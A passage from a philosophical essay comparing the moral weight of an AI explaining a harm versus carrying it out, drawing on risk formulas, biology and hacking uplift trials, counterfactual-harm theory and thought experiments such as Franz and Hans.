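We can apply his abstract example to the borrowed car. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a wild driver will take the car and a 5% chance that a careful driver will. The wild driver would have a 95% chance of injuring somebody, and the careful driver a 5% chance. Lending the car therefore creates a 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% chance of an injury through the wild driver and a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance through the careful one, or 90.5% in total. (The paper has 0.0025% for the second figure, but 0.0025 is the proportion, not the percentage.) If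 the careful driver takes the car and hits a pedestrian, the lender will have imposed a 90.5% risk of injury, compared with the driver's 5%.

Bazargan-Forward's inequality still holds for each driver individually, since 90.25% is less than 95% and 0.25% is less than 5%. The order reverses because the lender's risk adds up over everyone who might have driven, while the careful driver's risk comes only from her own driving. AI systems are often in the lender's position, because the same answer may reach both skilled and unskilled users. The person who ends up doing the harm may be one of those who were least likely to succeed.

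Bazargan-Forward concludes that if the downstream actor still seems worse in such a case, risk can't be the reason. He goes on to argue that the downstream actor also wrongs the contributor. A defender of the reductive view could reasonably say that the lender behaved worse than the careful driver, because the lender knowingly ran about 18 times the risk. The counterexample shows that the downstream actor sometimes runs the lower risk of harm, but it refutes the reductive view only if that actor is also clearly worse.

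The inequality compares a contributor with the person they help, whereas the information–action asymmetry compares an AI that helps a person with an AI that acts instead of the person. Although *ce* is never greater than *e*, it can be greater than *as*. For example, a skilled and determined thief might have *c* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.95, while an agent that is bad at using banking software might have *s* = 0.05. Explaining the method would then lead to theft about 90% of the time, and acting would lead to theft 5% of the time. On the reductive view, explaining is *worse* here. Anyone who thinks it is still worse for the agent to attempt the theft has a reason to look for a factor beyond probability.

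### Making harm certain and doing it

Describing informing as making a harm possible, and acting as making it happen, suggests that the two differ in how probable they make the harm. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes a similar use of words in theology, where people say that God did not make a murder occur but only allowed it. The survey reads this as a contrast between raising the probability of the murder to 1 and raising it from 0 to something less than 1. This contrast also matters morally, but it is separate from the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

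The earlier case of the poisoner shows that a person can do harm without making it certain. A person can also merely allow a harm that is certain. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes someone who doesn't water a plant that only she can water. The plant is sure to die, but she has only let it die. Similarly, we can't tell from *as* and *ce* which system is acting, so a matched pair can make them equal.

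A small *s* makes the comparison harder to judge, because we tend to condemn attempts even when they fail. The clumsy agent has still tried to rob somebody when it fails, but nobody says that the assistant attempted a theft if its explanation doesn't lead to one. A person who finds the clumsy agent worse might therefore be reacting to its nine failed attempts as well as its one success. A matched pair should preferably use high and equal probabilities, so that failures have little effect on the judgment.

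### How often instructions turn into ability

Nobody has published a reliable value of *e* for bank theft. Researchers have studied biology and computer hacking much more closely, because AI developers fear that their models could help unskilled people do serious harm in those fields. Researchers usually give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. They call the difference uplift, which corresponds roughly to *ce* − *r* for people who are already determined to try.

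The largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety classifiers that usually block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

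The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. This difference of one person means little, since the results are compatible with the models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded more often than the internet group in four of the five tasks, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Multiplying the invented thieves' 8% success rate by 1.42 gives about 11%, close to the 10% assumed for an explanation. But stealing from a bank account is very different from growing cells, so this doesn't confirm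 the invented number.

The trial was also less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It provides no evidence about *c*, because the participants were paid volunteers who were not asked to consider a crime. It also omitted hurdles that a real wrongdoer would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

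The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. A co-author, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), describes it as a snapshot and notes that developers released four frontier models while it was running. The result surprised most of the experts and experienced forecasters who had made predictions, and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. But the co-author warns that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. The results depend on both what a model can do and how well the participants use it, and people may learn to use models better.

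### Later evidence

There does not seem to be a comparable public trial of laboratory work with newer models. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cites the 153-person trial for laboratory tasks. But a November reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that a new trial could turn out differently. It uses the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and looks at one task in which people first had to choose the right materials on a computer and then use them at the bench.

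In the AI group, only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate among people who did so as high as 41%. The original coding had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. That suggested people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions.

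So part of what looked like human filtering was the AI's own error. A low *e* in the formula can come from a person following good instructions badly or from bad instructions, and better models remove only the second cause. People disagree about how much protection a person's inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that it is a weak defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the higher success rate in the reanalysis. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. In the Cambridge trial, however,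 heavier use of the models did not predict success in the one task where the researchers could check.

AI makes a much bigger difference when the work happens on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The UK institute found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. But a correct answer or a feasible plan is only the first part of *e*, and the Cambridge trial shows how much can go wrong afterwards.

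High-quality instructions don't guarantee a large added risk either, because the person might have done nearly as well without them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with or without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which was which. In every field, some model-assisted plans earned ratings for instruction equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological field. The help can therefore be excellent while *ce* − *r* in the formula stays small.

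Hacking is the closest of these fields to bank theft. In a trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI had mostly insignificant effects on whether people completed an attack from start to finish. Hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical experience. This trial also used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the models refused requests from half of the people with AI.

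The novices gained most on the first steps of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If so, an explanation can raise *c* as well as *e*. A clear set of steps can make a half-hearted thief decide that the job is worth trying, as well as giving the method to one who has already decided to steal. An estimate of *c* taken from people who never got an answer would then be too low.

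### How the agent's own chances compare

This evidence covers only one side of the comparison. We also need to know *s*, the chance that an AI would succeed if it did the job itself. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave the same biology problems to models working alone. The models often did better than novices using models, apparently because the novices failed to get the models' best answers. The tasks were problems to solve, not harms to carry out, but the results show that passing a model's work through a person can lower the chance of success even when the person is trying hard.

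Agents have also improved quickly at tasks that software can complete. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the most advanced models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, while those in mid-2025 completed over 40%. The success rate on beginner-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025, but it remained low on the later stages of a longer simulated attack. The institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, so its 2025 figures are a poor guide to current agents.

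The probability gap between acting and informing is therefore likely to be widest for harms that happen entirely on computers, such as emptying a bank account, where an agent can replace an unskilled user at every step. For physical work, an agent needs laboratory equipment it can control or a person to carry out its instructions. Without either, *s* is close to zero. In that setting, explaining may well be the more dangerous kind of help, and a general rule that acting is worse than informing would then rank the risks in the wrong order.

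Better models raise *e* as well as *s*, so the gap could shrink even for theft. An assistant that once offered a vague description of how accounts get emptied might now write a working script and correct it whenever the user reports an error. The user then has little to do but run it, and is nearly as likely to succeed as an agent would be. If *e* and *s* are equal and the agent has no approval step, the probability of harm differs only because the user might decide not to run the script.

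## Whether it matters that the harm would have happened anyway

The formulas for added risk subtract *r*, the chance that the theft happens even if the AI system refuses. Suppose a second thief is about to empty the same account and is certain to succeed. Then *r* is 1, and the AI system adds no risk whether it explains the theft or carries it out. By this measure, taking the money a moment before the second thief would is no worse than refusing.

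Many people accept "It's all on the web anyway" as a defence of explaining how fraudsters get into bank accounts, but few would accept "Somebody else would have robbed her" as a defence of robbery. If both excuses rely on the same fact, that the harm would have happened anyway, and only the first works, then counterfactual impact matters more when an AI informs than when it acts. Two cases could then have the same probability of harm and the same counterfactual impact but still differ morally, and the reductive view would be false.

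### Killers with a replacement ready

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder imagined an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same in the same way at the same time. Howard-Snyder used the case against the theory that a person merely allows a harm if it would have happened in their absence. On that theory, Franz merely allowed the death, but he obviously killed the prisoner. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she added that Hans's readiness "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

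A defender of the reductive view can agree that Franz killed the prisoner, because that is a point about what "kill" means. The remark about wrongdoing is harder to reconcile with the view, because Franz's counterfactual impact is zero.

In Howard-Snyder's other case, an assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot a man while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street. If Sassan hesitates, Baxter will shoot the man. Sassan knows this, and knows that he could turn his gun on Baxter, but he shoots the victim because he wants him dead. Howard-Snyder uses the case against Bennett's account of making and letting happen, which depends on how many of a person's options lead to the result. Most of Sassan's options led to the victim's death, so by Bennett's account he only let it happen, although his bullet killed the man.

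Bennett replied that the relevant result is the victim's death at a particular time, since everyone dies eventually. If Sassan had not fired, the victim would have died slightly later. But we can suppose that the victim is exposed for only a fraction of a second, so Baxter would have had to fire at exactly the same moment.

Franz is a better test than Sassan because Franz, as Howard-Snyder describes him, had no way to save the prisoner, whereas Sassan could have saved the victim by shooting Baxter. Compared with doing nothing, Sassan's shot makes no difference to whether the victim dies, but it does compared with the best thing he could have done. The same ambiguity arises for an AI agent asked to empty an account. If it could refuse and also warn the bank, it has more influence over the outcome than comparing its action with refusal alone would suggest.

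One might say that Franz contributed to the death without making a difference to it. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, argues that philosophers have often confused these two ideas of a cause. When eight marksmen each fire a fatal bullet into a prisoner, each contributes to the death, but none makes a difference to whether the prisoner dies.

Contribution can't be all that matters morally, because it is too common. If a dog barks while a stone is breaking a window, the sound very slightly changes how the glass breaks, so the dog contributes. Contribution also doesn't separate acting from informing. An assistant contributes to a theft if the thief follows its instructions, just as an agent does if it moves the money.

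### Glover's defence of counting consequences

Other philosophers have taken the excuse more seriously. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper, cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a torturer could usually say the same. Most people would dismiss the excuse in those cases, but it is very hard to refute if we judge decisions by the difference they make.

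Glover mainly answers that such decisions usually make more difference than they seem to. The scientist who refuses the job might find useful work instead, while the person who takes it might not have looked for any. Refusing on principle may also slightly lower colleagues' regard for weapons research, and it lets the scientist campaign against that research without looking like a hypocrite. Accepting may change the scientist too, since someone who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible has to keep up a deception and may struggle to stay honest in the rest of life.

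Small effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When a currency loses buyers, confidence in it falls, and more buyers leave. One person's refusal might start or slow a spiral, although people can rarely tell in advance whether it will.

Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. The scientist might be obscure, have a large family to support and have no chance of other work. The remaining objection is that he shouldn't do it himself, whatever anyone else does. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. He rejects it as a guide to action because other people may suffer when we refuse to take part. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, summarizes his position as the view that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference.

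Glover can still think badly of Franz, because he separates judging an act from judging a person. He argues that people confuse the two. We may admire someone for refusing to do something, even if the refusal was a mistake. By the same reasoning, we can despise Franz for being willing to torture while believing that his decision made nothing worse. Howard-Snyder's judgment might then be a response to Franz's character more than to his act.

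Looking at justification helps to separate the two, because it lets us give the killer a decent motive. In an example by Bernard Williams, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, notes that many philosophers who reject consequentialism still think Jim may accept. Most of them would forbid him to save the nineteen by killing someone in the next village whom the soldiers had no plan to harm, so it must also matter to them that the villager he shoots would have died anyway. Counterfactual impact therefore counts for killing as well as for informing.

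But the fact that a harm would have happened anyway isn't always enough to justify causing it. In a variation by Victor Tadros, the soldiers mean to kill only one villager, and they offer Jim some jellybeans if he does it for them. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts, and the jellybeans would otherwise go to waste, yet Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill. When someone else is certain to kill the victim anyway, it seems that killing him still needs some justification, but saving nineteen lives can be enough, where otherwise it would take far more.

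The pattern looks much the same for giving information. Suppose the soldiers can't find the villager, Jim knows where he is hiding, and another man is certain to tell them within a minute. It seems defensible for Jim to tell the soldiers in order to save nineteen others, but vile to tell them for jellybeans. Christensen suggests that people who profit from a victim's plight like this treat it as an opportunity, unlike a funeral director, who earns money from a death by easing its effects. That complaint applies to Jim whether he shoots the villager or betrays him.

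### Measuring harm when there is a backup

A formal definition might show whether a backup cancels a harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the idea that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To turn this into a number, they choose a default action for comparison and give each outcome a utility, which measures how good it is for the person affected. If we know what would have happened under the default, the definition comes to this:

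harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

If the person is better off than they would have been otherwise, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit. If we don't know what would have happened, we average the harm over the possibilities, using what we have learned from the actual outcome.

An action can count as harmful by this measure even when it adds no risk. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but the first kills nobody, while the second kills a fifth of the patients who would have recovered without it, or 10% of all patients.

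The same reasoning applies to theft. Suppose 100 would-be thieves each have a different victim in mind, and 8 would succeed without help. If they all use a clumsy agent that also succeeds for 8 of them, and the clients it fails don't try again, the added risk is zero. But if the agent's successes are unrelated to which thieves could have managed alone, then on average 0.08 × 0.92 × 100 = 7.36 of the victims would otherwise have kept their money, while another 7.36 people escape a theft that would have happened. An explanation that led to 8 successes could change who is robbed in the same way. A matched pair of cases must therefore also have equal counterfactual impact on particular people, but this impact doesn't favour informing over acting.

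The choice of default also needs care. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but she hasn't harmed him, because the default is that she keeps them. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him.

Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. In this case of pre-emption, Bob ends up without clubs either way, so the simple comparison gives a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues answer that Alice's theft affects Bob along two paths: it takes his clubs, and it stops Eve from taking them. To isolate the first path, they hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them. If having clubs has a utility of 1 and not having them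 has a utility of 0, Alice's theft does a harm of 1.

They call this direct harm. Indirect harm is the harm an act causes by changing another variable, such as someone else's choice, which then affects the victim. Total harm takes every path into account, and in Bob's case it is 0.

An opponent of the reductive view might try to use this distinction. When an assistant explains how to commit a theft, every path from the explanation to the victim passes through the user's choice. If we count only paths that avoid that choice, explaining never does direct harm, while an agent that empties the account does, even if another thief would have emptied it anyway. The fact that the harm would have happened anyway would then excuse informing but not acting, which is the pattern in the puzzle.

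But Richens and colleagues set Eve aside because she is the backup, not because she is a person who makes a choice. When the assistant explains, the backup is the web page that the user would otherwise have read. If we hold fixed that the user didn't read the page and take away the assistant's answer, the user doesn't know the method and can't steal. The harm of explaining is then 1, the same as the harm of acting. If we instead let both backups operate, the harm is 0 in both cases. The two harms differ only if we ignore the backup when an AI acts and include it when an AI informs.

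The definition doesn't tell us whether to use direct or total harm. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach Eve, shoots him so that he dies quickly. They use direct harm for the theft, because Alice seems to have harmed Bob, and total harm for the shooting, because she seems not to have. They say that whether Alice harmed Bob has no single answer until we specify which kind of harm we mean. Someone who uses direct harm for actions and total harm for information has therefore restated the asymmetry in mathematical terms, and still needs a reason for treating them differently.

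### Raising the chance of a harm or the chance of causing it

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) considers backups from the perspective of the person or system that acts. Under one earlier theory, by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, people are responsible for an outcome if they caused it and could have made it less likely that they would cause it. Under another, based on work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, responsibility depends on whether they could have made the outcome itself less likely. The two theories usually give the same answer, but Beckers describes a case involving a bomb in which their answers differ.

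Two assassins each control a switch, and three detonators are wired to a bomb. The first detonator works if only the first assassin's switch is on, the second if only the second assassin's switch is on, and the third whenever the first assassin's switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on.

| The second assassin's choice | If the first switch is on (60%) | If the first switch is off (40%) | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
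|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on | Explosion he doesn't cause | Explosion he causes | 100% | 40% |
| Switch off | Explosion he partly causes | No explosion | 60% | 60% |

Leaving the switch off is listed as a partial cause because the first detonator works only when the second switch is off, even though the third detonator would have set off the bomb by itself. In the story, the second assassin turns his switch on, the first leaves his off, and the bomb explodes. The second assassin made an explosion certain, but he chose the option that was less likely to make him its cause. Beckers thinks he is clearly responsible, so the probability of the outcome has to take priority over the probability of causing it.

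Beckers keeps the probability of causing the outcome as a tie-breaker. Suppose each of ten marksmen in a firing squad knows that the other nine will shoot. None of them can affect whether the prisoner dies. If only the probability of death mattered, nobody would be responsible for it, which Beckers finds unacceptable. He therefore holds a marksman responsible if the marksman could have made himself less likely to cause the death without making the death more likely.

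He also proposes a degree of responsibility, which in simple cases is:

responsibility = increase in the chance of the outcome + α × increase in the chance of causing it

Beckers leaves open the value of α, which sets how much causing the outcome matters relative to making it more likely. Without Hans, torturing the prisoner would have raised both the chance of the outcome and the chance that Franz caused it from 0 to 1, for a total of 1 + α. With Hans certain to step in, the first increase is 0 and the total is α. By this formula, Franz is still responsible, but less than he would be without Hans, whereas Howard-Snyder thought Hans made no difference to Franz's responsibility.

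The formula gives the same result for informing. Suppose a thief is sure to follow an assistant's instructions, and would have found identical instructions elsewhere. Explaining doesn't make the theft more likely, but the explanation is a cause of the theft, so the total is again α. The total is also α for an agent that transfers the money moments before another thief would have. Beckers's tie-breaker is a factor beyond the three in the reductive view, but it applies equally in both cases. To derive an asymmetry from it, one would have to argue that causing a harm through another person's free choice counts for less than causing it without one.

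### Why the two excuses seem so different

A defender of the reductive view still has to explain why "it's on the web" sounds like a much better excuse than "someone else would have done it". One explanation is that backups for actions are rarely certain. Anyone can look up a web page at any time, but Hans might have had a sore throat too, or lost his nerve. If there was a 90% chance that Hans would replace Franz, Franz added 10 percentage points to the prisoner's risk of a terrible death.

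People who offer this excuse also have an interest in exaggerating how certain it was that the harm would have happened anyway. Discussing governments that sell arms to oppressive regimes, Christensen distinguishes a seller who had good evidence that the buyer could get the same weapons elsewhere from one who lacked it but turned out to be right. A seller who expected the sale to make a difference isn't excused by learning later that it didn't. Christensen adds that another seller in the market may lower the price and let the buyer afford more weapons. Similarly, cheap criminal AI agents might increase the number of thefts instead of replacing human thieves.

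These points explain much of why people ordinarily distrust the excuse. But they don't apply when the backup is certain, easy and identical, and Franz still seems to do wrong in that case.

Another explanation is that refusing may deter others, as Glover argued. An AI system may have more of this influence than an obscure scientist, because developers can apply the same refusal across a very large number of conversations. If several developers each say that a rival's product would do the harm anyway, a refusal by one might lead the others to refuse too. But suppose Franz could stay at home by faking a sore throat, and nobody would ever learn the real reason. Hans would take his place and no one would be deterred, yet it would still seem wrong for Franz to go to work.

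The best explanation is that information usually benefits innocent people. In the earlier example, 9,900 of 10,000 people who asked how thieves empty accounts had harmless reasons. If the answer is available elsewhere and the other 100 are exactly as likely to steal without the AI's help, answering does no additional harm and helps some of the 9,900 protect their savings. This removes the main objection to answering, and the benefits remain a reason to do it. Emptying a stranger's account has no such benefits, so there is no reason to do it even if the theft would have happened anyway.

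We can check this with a case of informing that has no such benefits. A man tells the secret police where a family is hiding, when a neighbour is certain to tell them at the same moment. He has only supplied information, and the police would have had it anyway, but hardly anyone would excuse him. In the opposite case, that of Jim and the nineteen villagers, an action greatly benefits innocent people, and the fact that the harm would have happened anyway is a good part of its defence. So the contrast between the two excuses seems to depend less on whether someone informs or acts than on who benefits.

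That solves the puzzle, but defenders of the reductive view still have to decide what to say about Franz and the informer. They can follow Glover and say that both are wicked men whose acts made nothing worse, or follow Beckers and say that knowingly becoming a cause of a harm is wrong even when the harm is inevitable. The second option is more plausible, and it is compatible with the reductive view, which only concerns the *difference* between informing and acting. But it implies that added risk isn't a complete measure of wrongdoing. Many people will also think Franz worse than the informer, but the cases differ too much for us to tell why, since one man tortures somebody to death and the other says where a family is.

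### Instructions for making dangerous gases

In an example from Anthropic's constitution, the fact that information is available elsewhere is not enough on its own to justify providing it. Askell and colleagues imagine 1,000 users asking Claude which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and the answer is easy to find, so it is probably fine for Claude to say which chemicals not to combine and why. Refusing would insult those users, and answering would give little extra help to the few who mean harm.

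Claude should be more hesitant to give detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home. Askell and colleagues say that providing them without hesitation "isn't in line with its character", even if the user could find them elsewhere. Similarly, they say Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not if the user says the knife is for killing their sister, even though the advice is just as easy to find in that case.

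The three factors explain part of this. Someone who wants exact steps for making a poisonous gas is more likely to mean harm than someone who asks what to avoid, so the share of malicious requests, *m*, is higher. The steps are also less useful to people who only want to stay safe. But if the instructions are just as easy to get elsewhere, a higher *m* doesn't add risk, because *m* multiplies a difference of zero. So either the appeal to character adds something, or the authors doubt that the instructions available elsewhere are as good as Claude's help.

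It can be read as a version of the Solzhenitsyn principle, on which Claude shouldn't supply the recipe even if others do. It can also be read as a claim about consequences. Elsewhere in the constitution, Askell and colleagues say that training a model on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. A model that learns to help would-be poisoners whenever a search engine would might become less careful when its help does make a difference. This resembles Glover's worry about the scientist who can't confine dishonesty to one part of life.

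The constitution also counts harm to Anthropic that arises because Claude, rather than another AI or a person, did something. Claude can avoid causing this harm by refusing, even if someone else would then do the same thing. If a rival's chatbot supplies the recipe, Anthropic's reputation doesn't suffer. This harm could well be greater when an agent commits a crime than when an assistant describes one, which would give a developer a further reason to be stricter about actions. But that reason wouldn't show that acting wrongs the victim more, because it concerns harm to the developer.

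The passage on gases, at least as worded, counts against the idea that availability can excuse giving information but never excuses acting. Claude would only be informing, and the information is available, but Anthropic still wants it to hesitate.

### Harms with more than enough causes

A backup waits in case the first person fails to act. In other cases, more people act than the harm requires, and each can say that the rest were enough. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland discuss this problem in their 2016 book *Responding to Global Poverty*, using the example of Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into the lake until the water covers the island and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough, so Robinson would have drowned even without Tom's load.

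If making no difference were a complete excuse, all fifty-one could use it, and nobody would have done anything wrong. Barry and Øverland find this hard to believe, partly because it seems permissible to use force against Tom and the others to save Robinson. Their alternative, as described in a critique of their view, *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), is that an act can be wrong because it might become one of the conditions that actually bring about the harm. If people add their waste one after another, the first forty loads drown Robinson and the last eleven don't contribute. If they all add it at once, every load probably contributes. Tom has a reason not to add his load as long as it might contribute. The reason is stronger when the chance is higher or the harm is worse, but the burden of refraining can outweigh it.

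On this view, it matters whether someone already has the information or could have found it elsewhere, though people call both "available". If a thief has already read a full set of instructions and then asks an assistant to repeat them, the assistant is like someone who adds waste after Robinson has drowned, and its answer may play no part in the theft. If the thief could have read the instructions elsewhere but got them from the assistant, the answer is among the actual causes. The distinction also applies to actions. An agent takes nothing if the account it tries to rob is already empty, but it takes all the money if it gets there just before another thief.

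Consequentialists can instead look for a hidden chance of making a difference. Kagan (2011) considers harms to which most individual acts seem to make no difference. In his best-known example, a shop orders 25 more chickens for every 25 it sells. Most purchases trigger no order, but if a buyer has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting whether 25 chickens die, the purchase causes one death on average. This argument works only while buyers are uncertain. If they all know that the shop will sell exactly 67 chickens, they know that 50 replacements will die whatever any one of them does, so Kagan's argument gives them no reason to refrain. Barry and Øverland can still object to the first 50 purchases, since those are part of what brings about the orders.

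*Individual contributions to collective harm* argues that their proposal has similar gaps. The proposal gives no reason against the last 17 purchases if those buyers know their place in the queue, or against any purchase if the shop sells only 24. The paper also argues that the reason the proposal does give may be very weak for harms as large as climate change, because one person's emissions contribute so little. That objection is weaker for a bank theft, because a thief may get the entire method from one assistant's explanation.

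A more basic objection is that Barry and Øverland don't explain why it is wrong to be part of the set if the harm would have happened anyway. The group as a whole does wrong, but it doesn't follow that each member does. They could answer that each load slightly changes when or how Robinson dies, but this answer fails if we stipulate that the change is too small to matter, as we did with Sassan and Baxter.

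Anyone who thinks Franz acts wrongly has to reject this objection or explain in some other way why he is wrong. If contributing to a harm is wrong, even when other people's contributions would have been enough, because the contributor is one of its actual causes, then a developer has a reason to train its models to refuse even when a rival's product would comply. That reason applies to an assistant whose explanation the thief uses as well as to an agent that moves the money.

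## The human decision as a check on harm

Human filtering seems the most closely tied of the three factors to the difference between informing and acting, because information does no harm until a person uses it. That person's free choice might also shift some of the responsibility onto them, but that would be a separate effect. Their decision is useful as a safeguard only because it makes harm less likely, so an automatic check that stopped the same harms would work just as well.

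### What a person can do before harm occurs

A would-be thief who has read an AI's instructions may give up or lack the skill to finish, and other people may also stop him. If he works at the bank, a large payment may need a second person's signature, and if he is an outsider, the fraud department may freeze the transfer. A person can also notice a mistake in the AI's output, which matters most when the user is honest and wants it to be right.

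An agent that makes the transfer itself removes only some of these safeguards. The user still has to decide to ask for the theft, but has no later chance to reconsider unless the agent waits for confirmation. The user's mistakes in carrying out the theft can also no longer make it fail. But the fraud department can freeze a suspicious transfer whether a person or an agent ordered it, and an agent may be easier to stop than a bank employee if the bank has given it less access.

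Lack of skill protects people only when the user means harm, so we can't say how good a filter someone is without knowing what they are trying to do. If an honest user asks how to move their savings to a new account and the AI gets it wrong, they are less likely to notice if they know little about banking. If the user is a thief, a mistake in the instructions protects the victim, and a thief who can spot it is more dangerous. The models' bad advice in the Cambridge laboratory trial would be reassuring if the participants had been making a weapon and alarming if they had been making a medicine.

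### When the AI makes a mistake

The formulas for added risk cover thefts that somebody wants to commit, and leave out harms that nobody asked for. Suppose an honest user is moving their savings, and the AI gets the account number wrong with chance *x*. If it gives the number to the user, who has to type it in, the user may compare it with a bank statement and catch the mistake, with chance *k*. If an agent makes the transfer without a check, nobody compares anything. So:

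risk of advice = *x*(1 − *k*)

risk of unchecked action = *x*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI gets 2% of transfers wrong (*x* = 0.02) and users who get advice catch 70% of its errors (*k* = 0.7). The risk is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 for advice and 0.02 for action. Out of 10,000 transfers, the AI gets 200 wrong either way. Users who get advice catch 140 of these and send the other 60 payments to a stranger, while the agent sends all 200. Acting is more than three times as risky, although the AI is equally reliable.

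That gap depends on two assumptions, that users check advice and that nobody checks the agent. Either can fail. If the agent displays the account number and waits for approval, and the user compares it with the statement as before, the risk of acting falls to 0.006. If the user pastes the AI's number into the bank's website without looking at it, the risk of advice rises to 0.02. We can cover all these cases with one formula by letting *q* be the share of outputs that somebody checks:

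risk = *x*(1 − *qk*)

| How the transfer happens | Share checked (*q*) | Wrong transfers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| User reads the advice every time | 1 | 60 |
| User reads the advice half the time | 0.5 | 130 |
| User never reads the advice | 0 | 200 |
| User checks and approves each action | 1 | 60 |
| Agent acts without approval | 0 | 200 |

The user might also introduce a mistake, such as mistyping an account number that the AI got right. If that happens with chance *h*, and nobody notices, it adds (1 − *x*)*h* to the risk of advice. With the same invented values, advice becomes as risky as unchecked action when *h* is 0.014 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.4%. A user who mistypes numbers more often than that, or about one in 70, would be safer letting the agent act. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help, which suggests that this isn't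 a remote possibility, at least on hard problems.

The AI's own error rate may differ too. An agent with access to the account can read the number from the bank's records, while a chatbot may have to rely on what the user says. But an agent also has to carry out every step and may go wrong at any of them. A matched pair therefore has to equalize both *x* and the chance that somebody catches the mistake.

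### How often people catch mistakes

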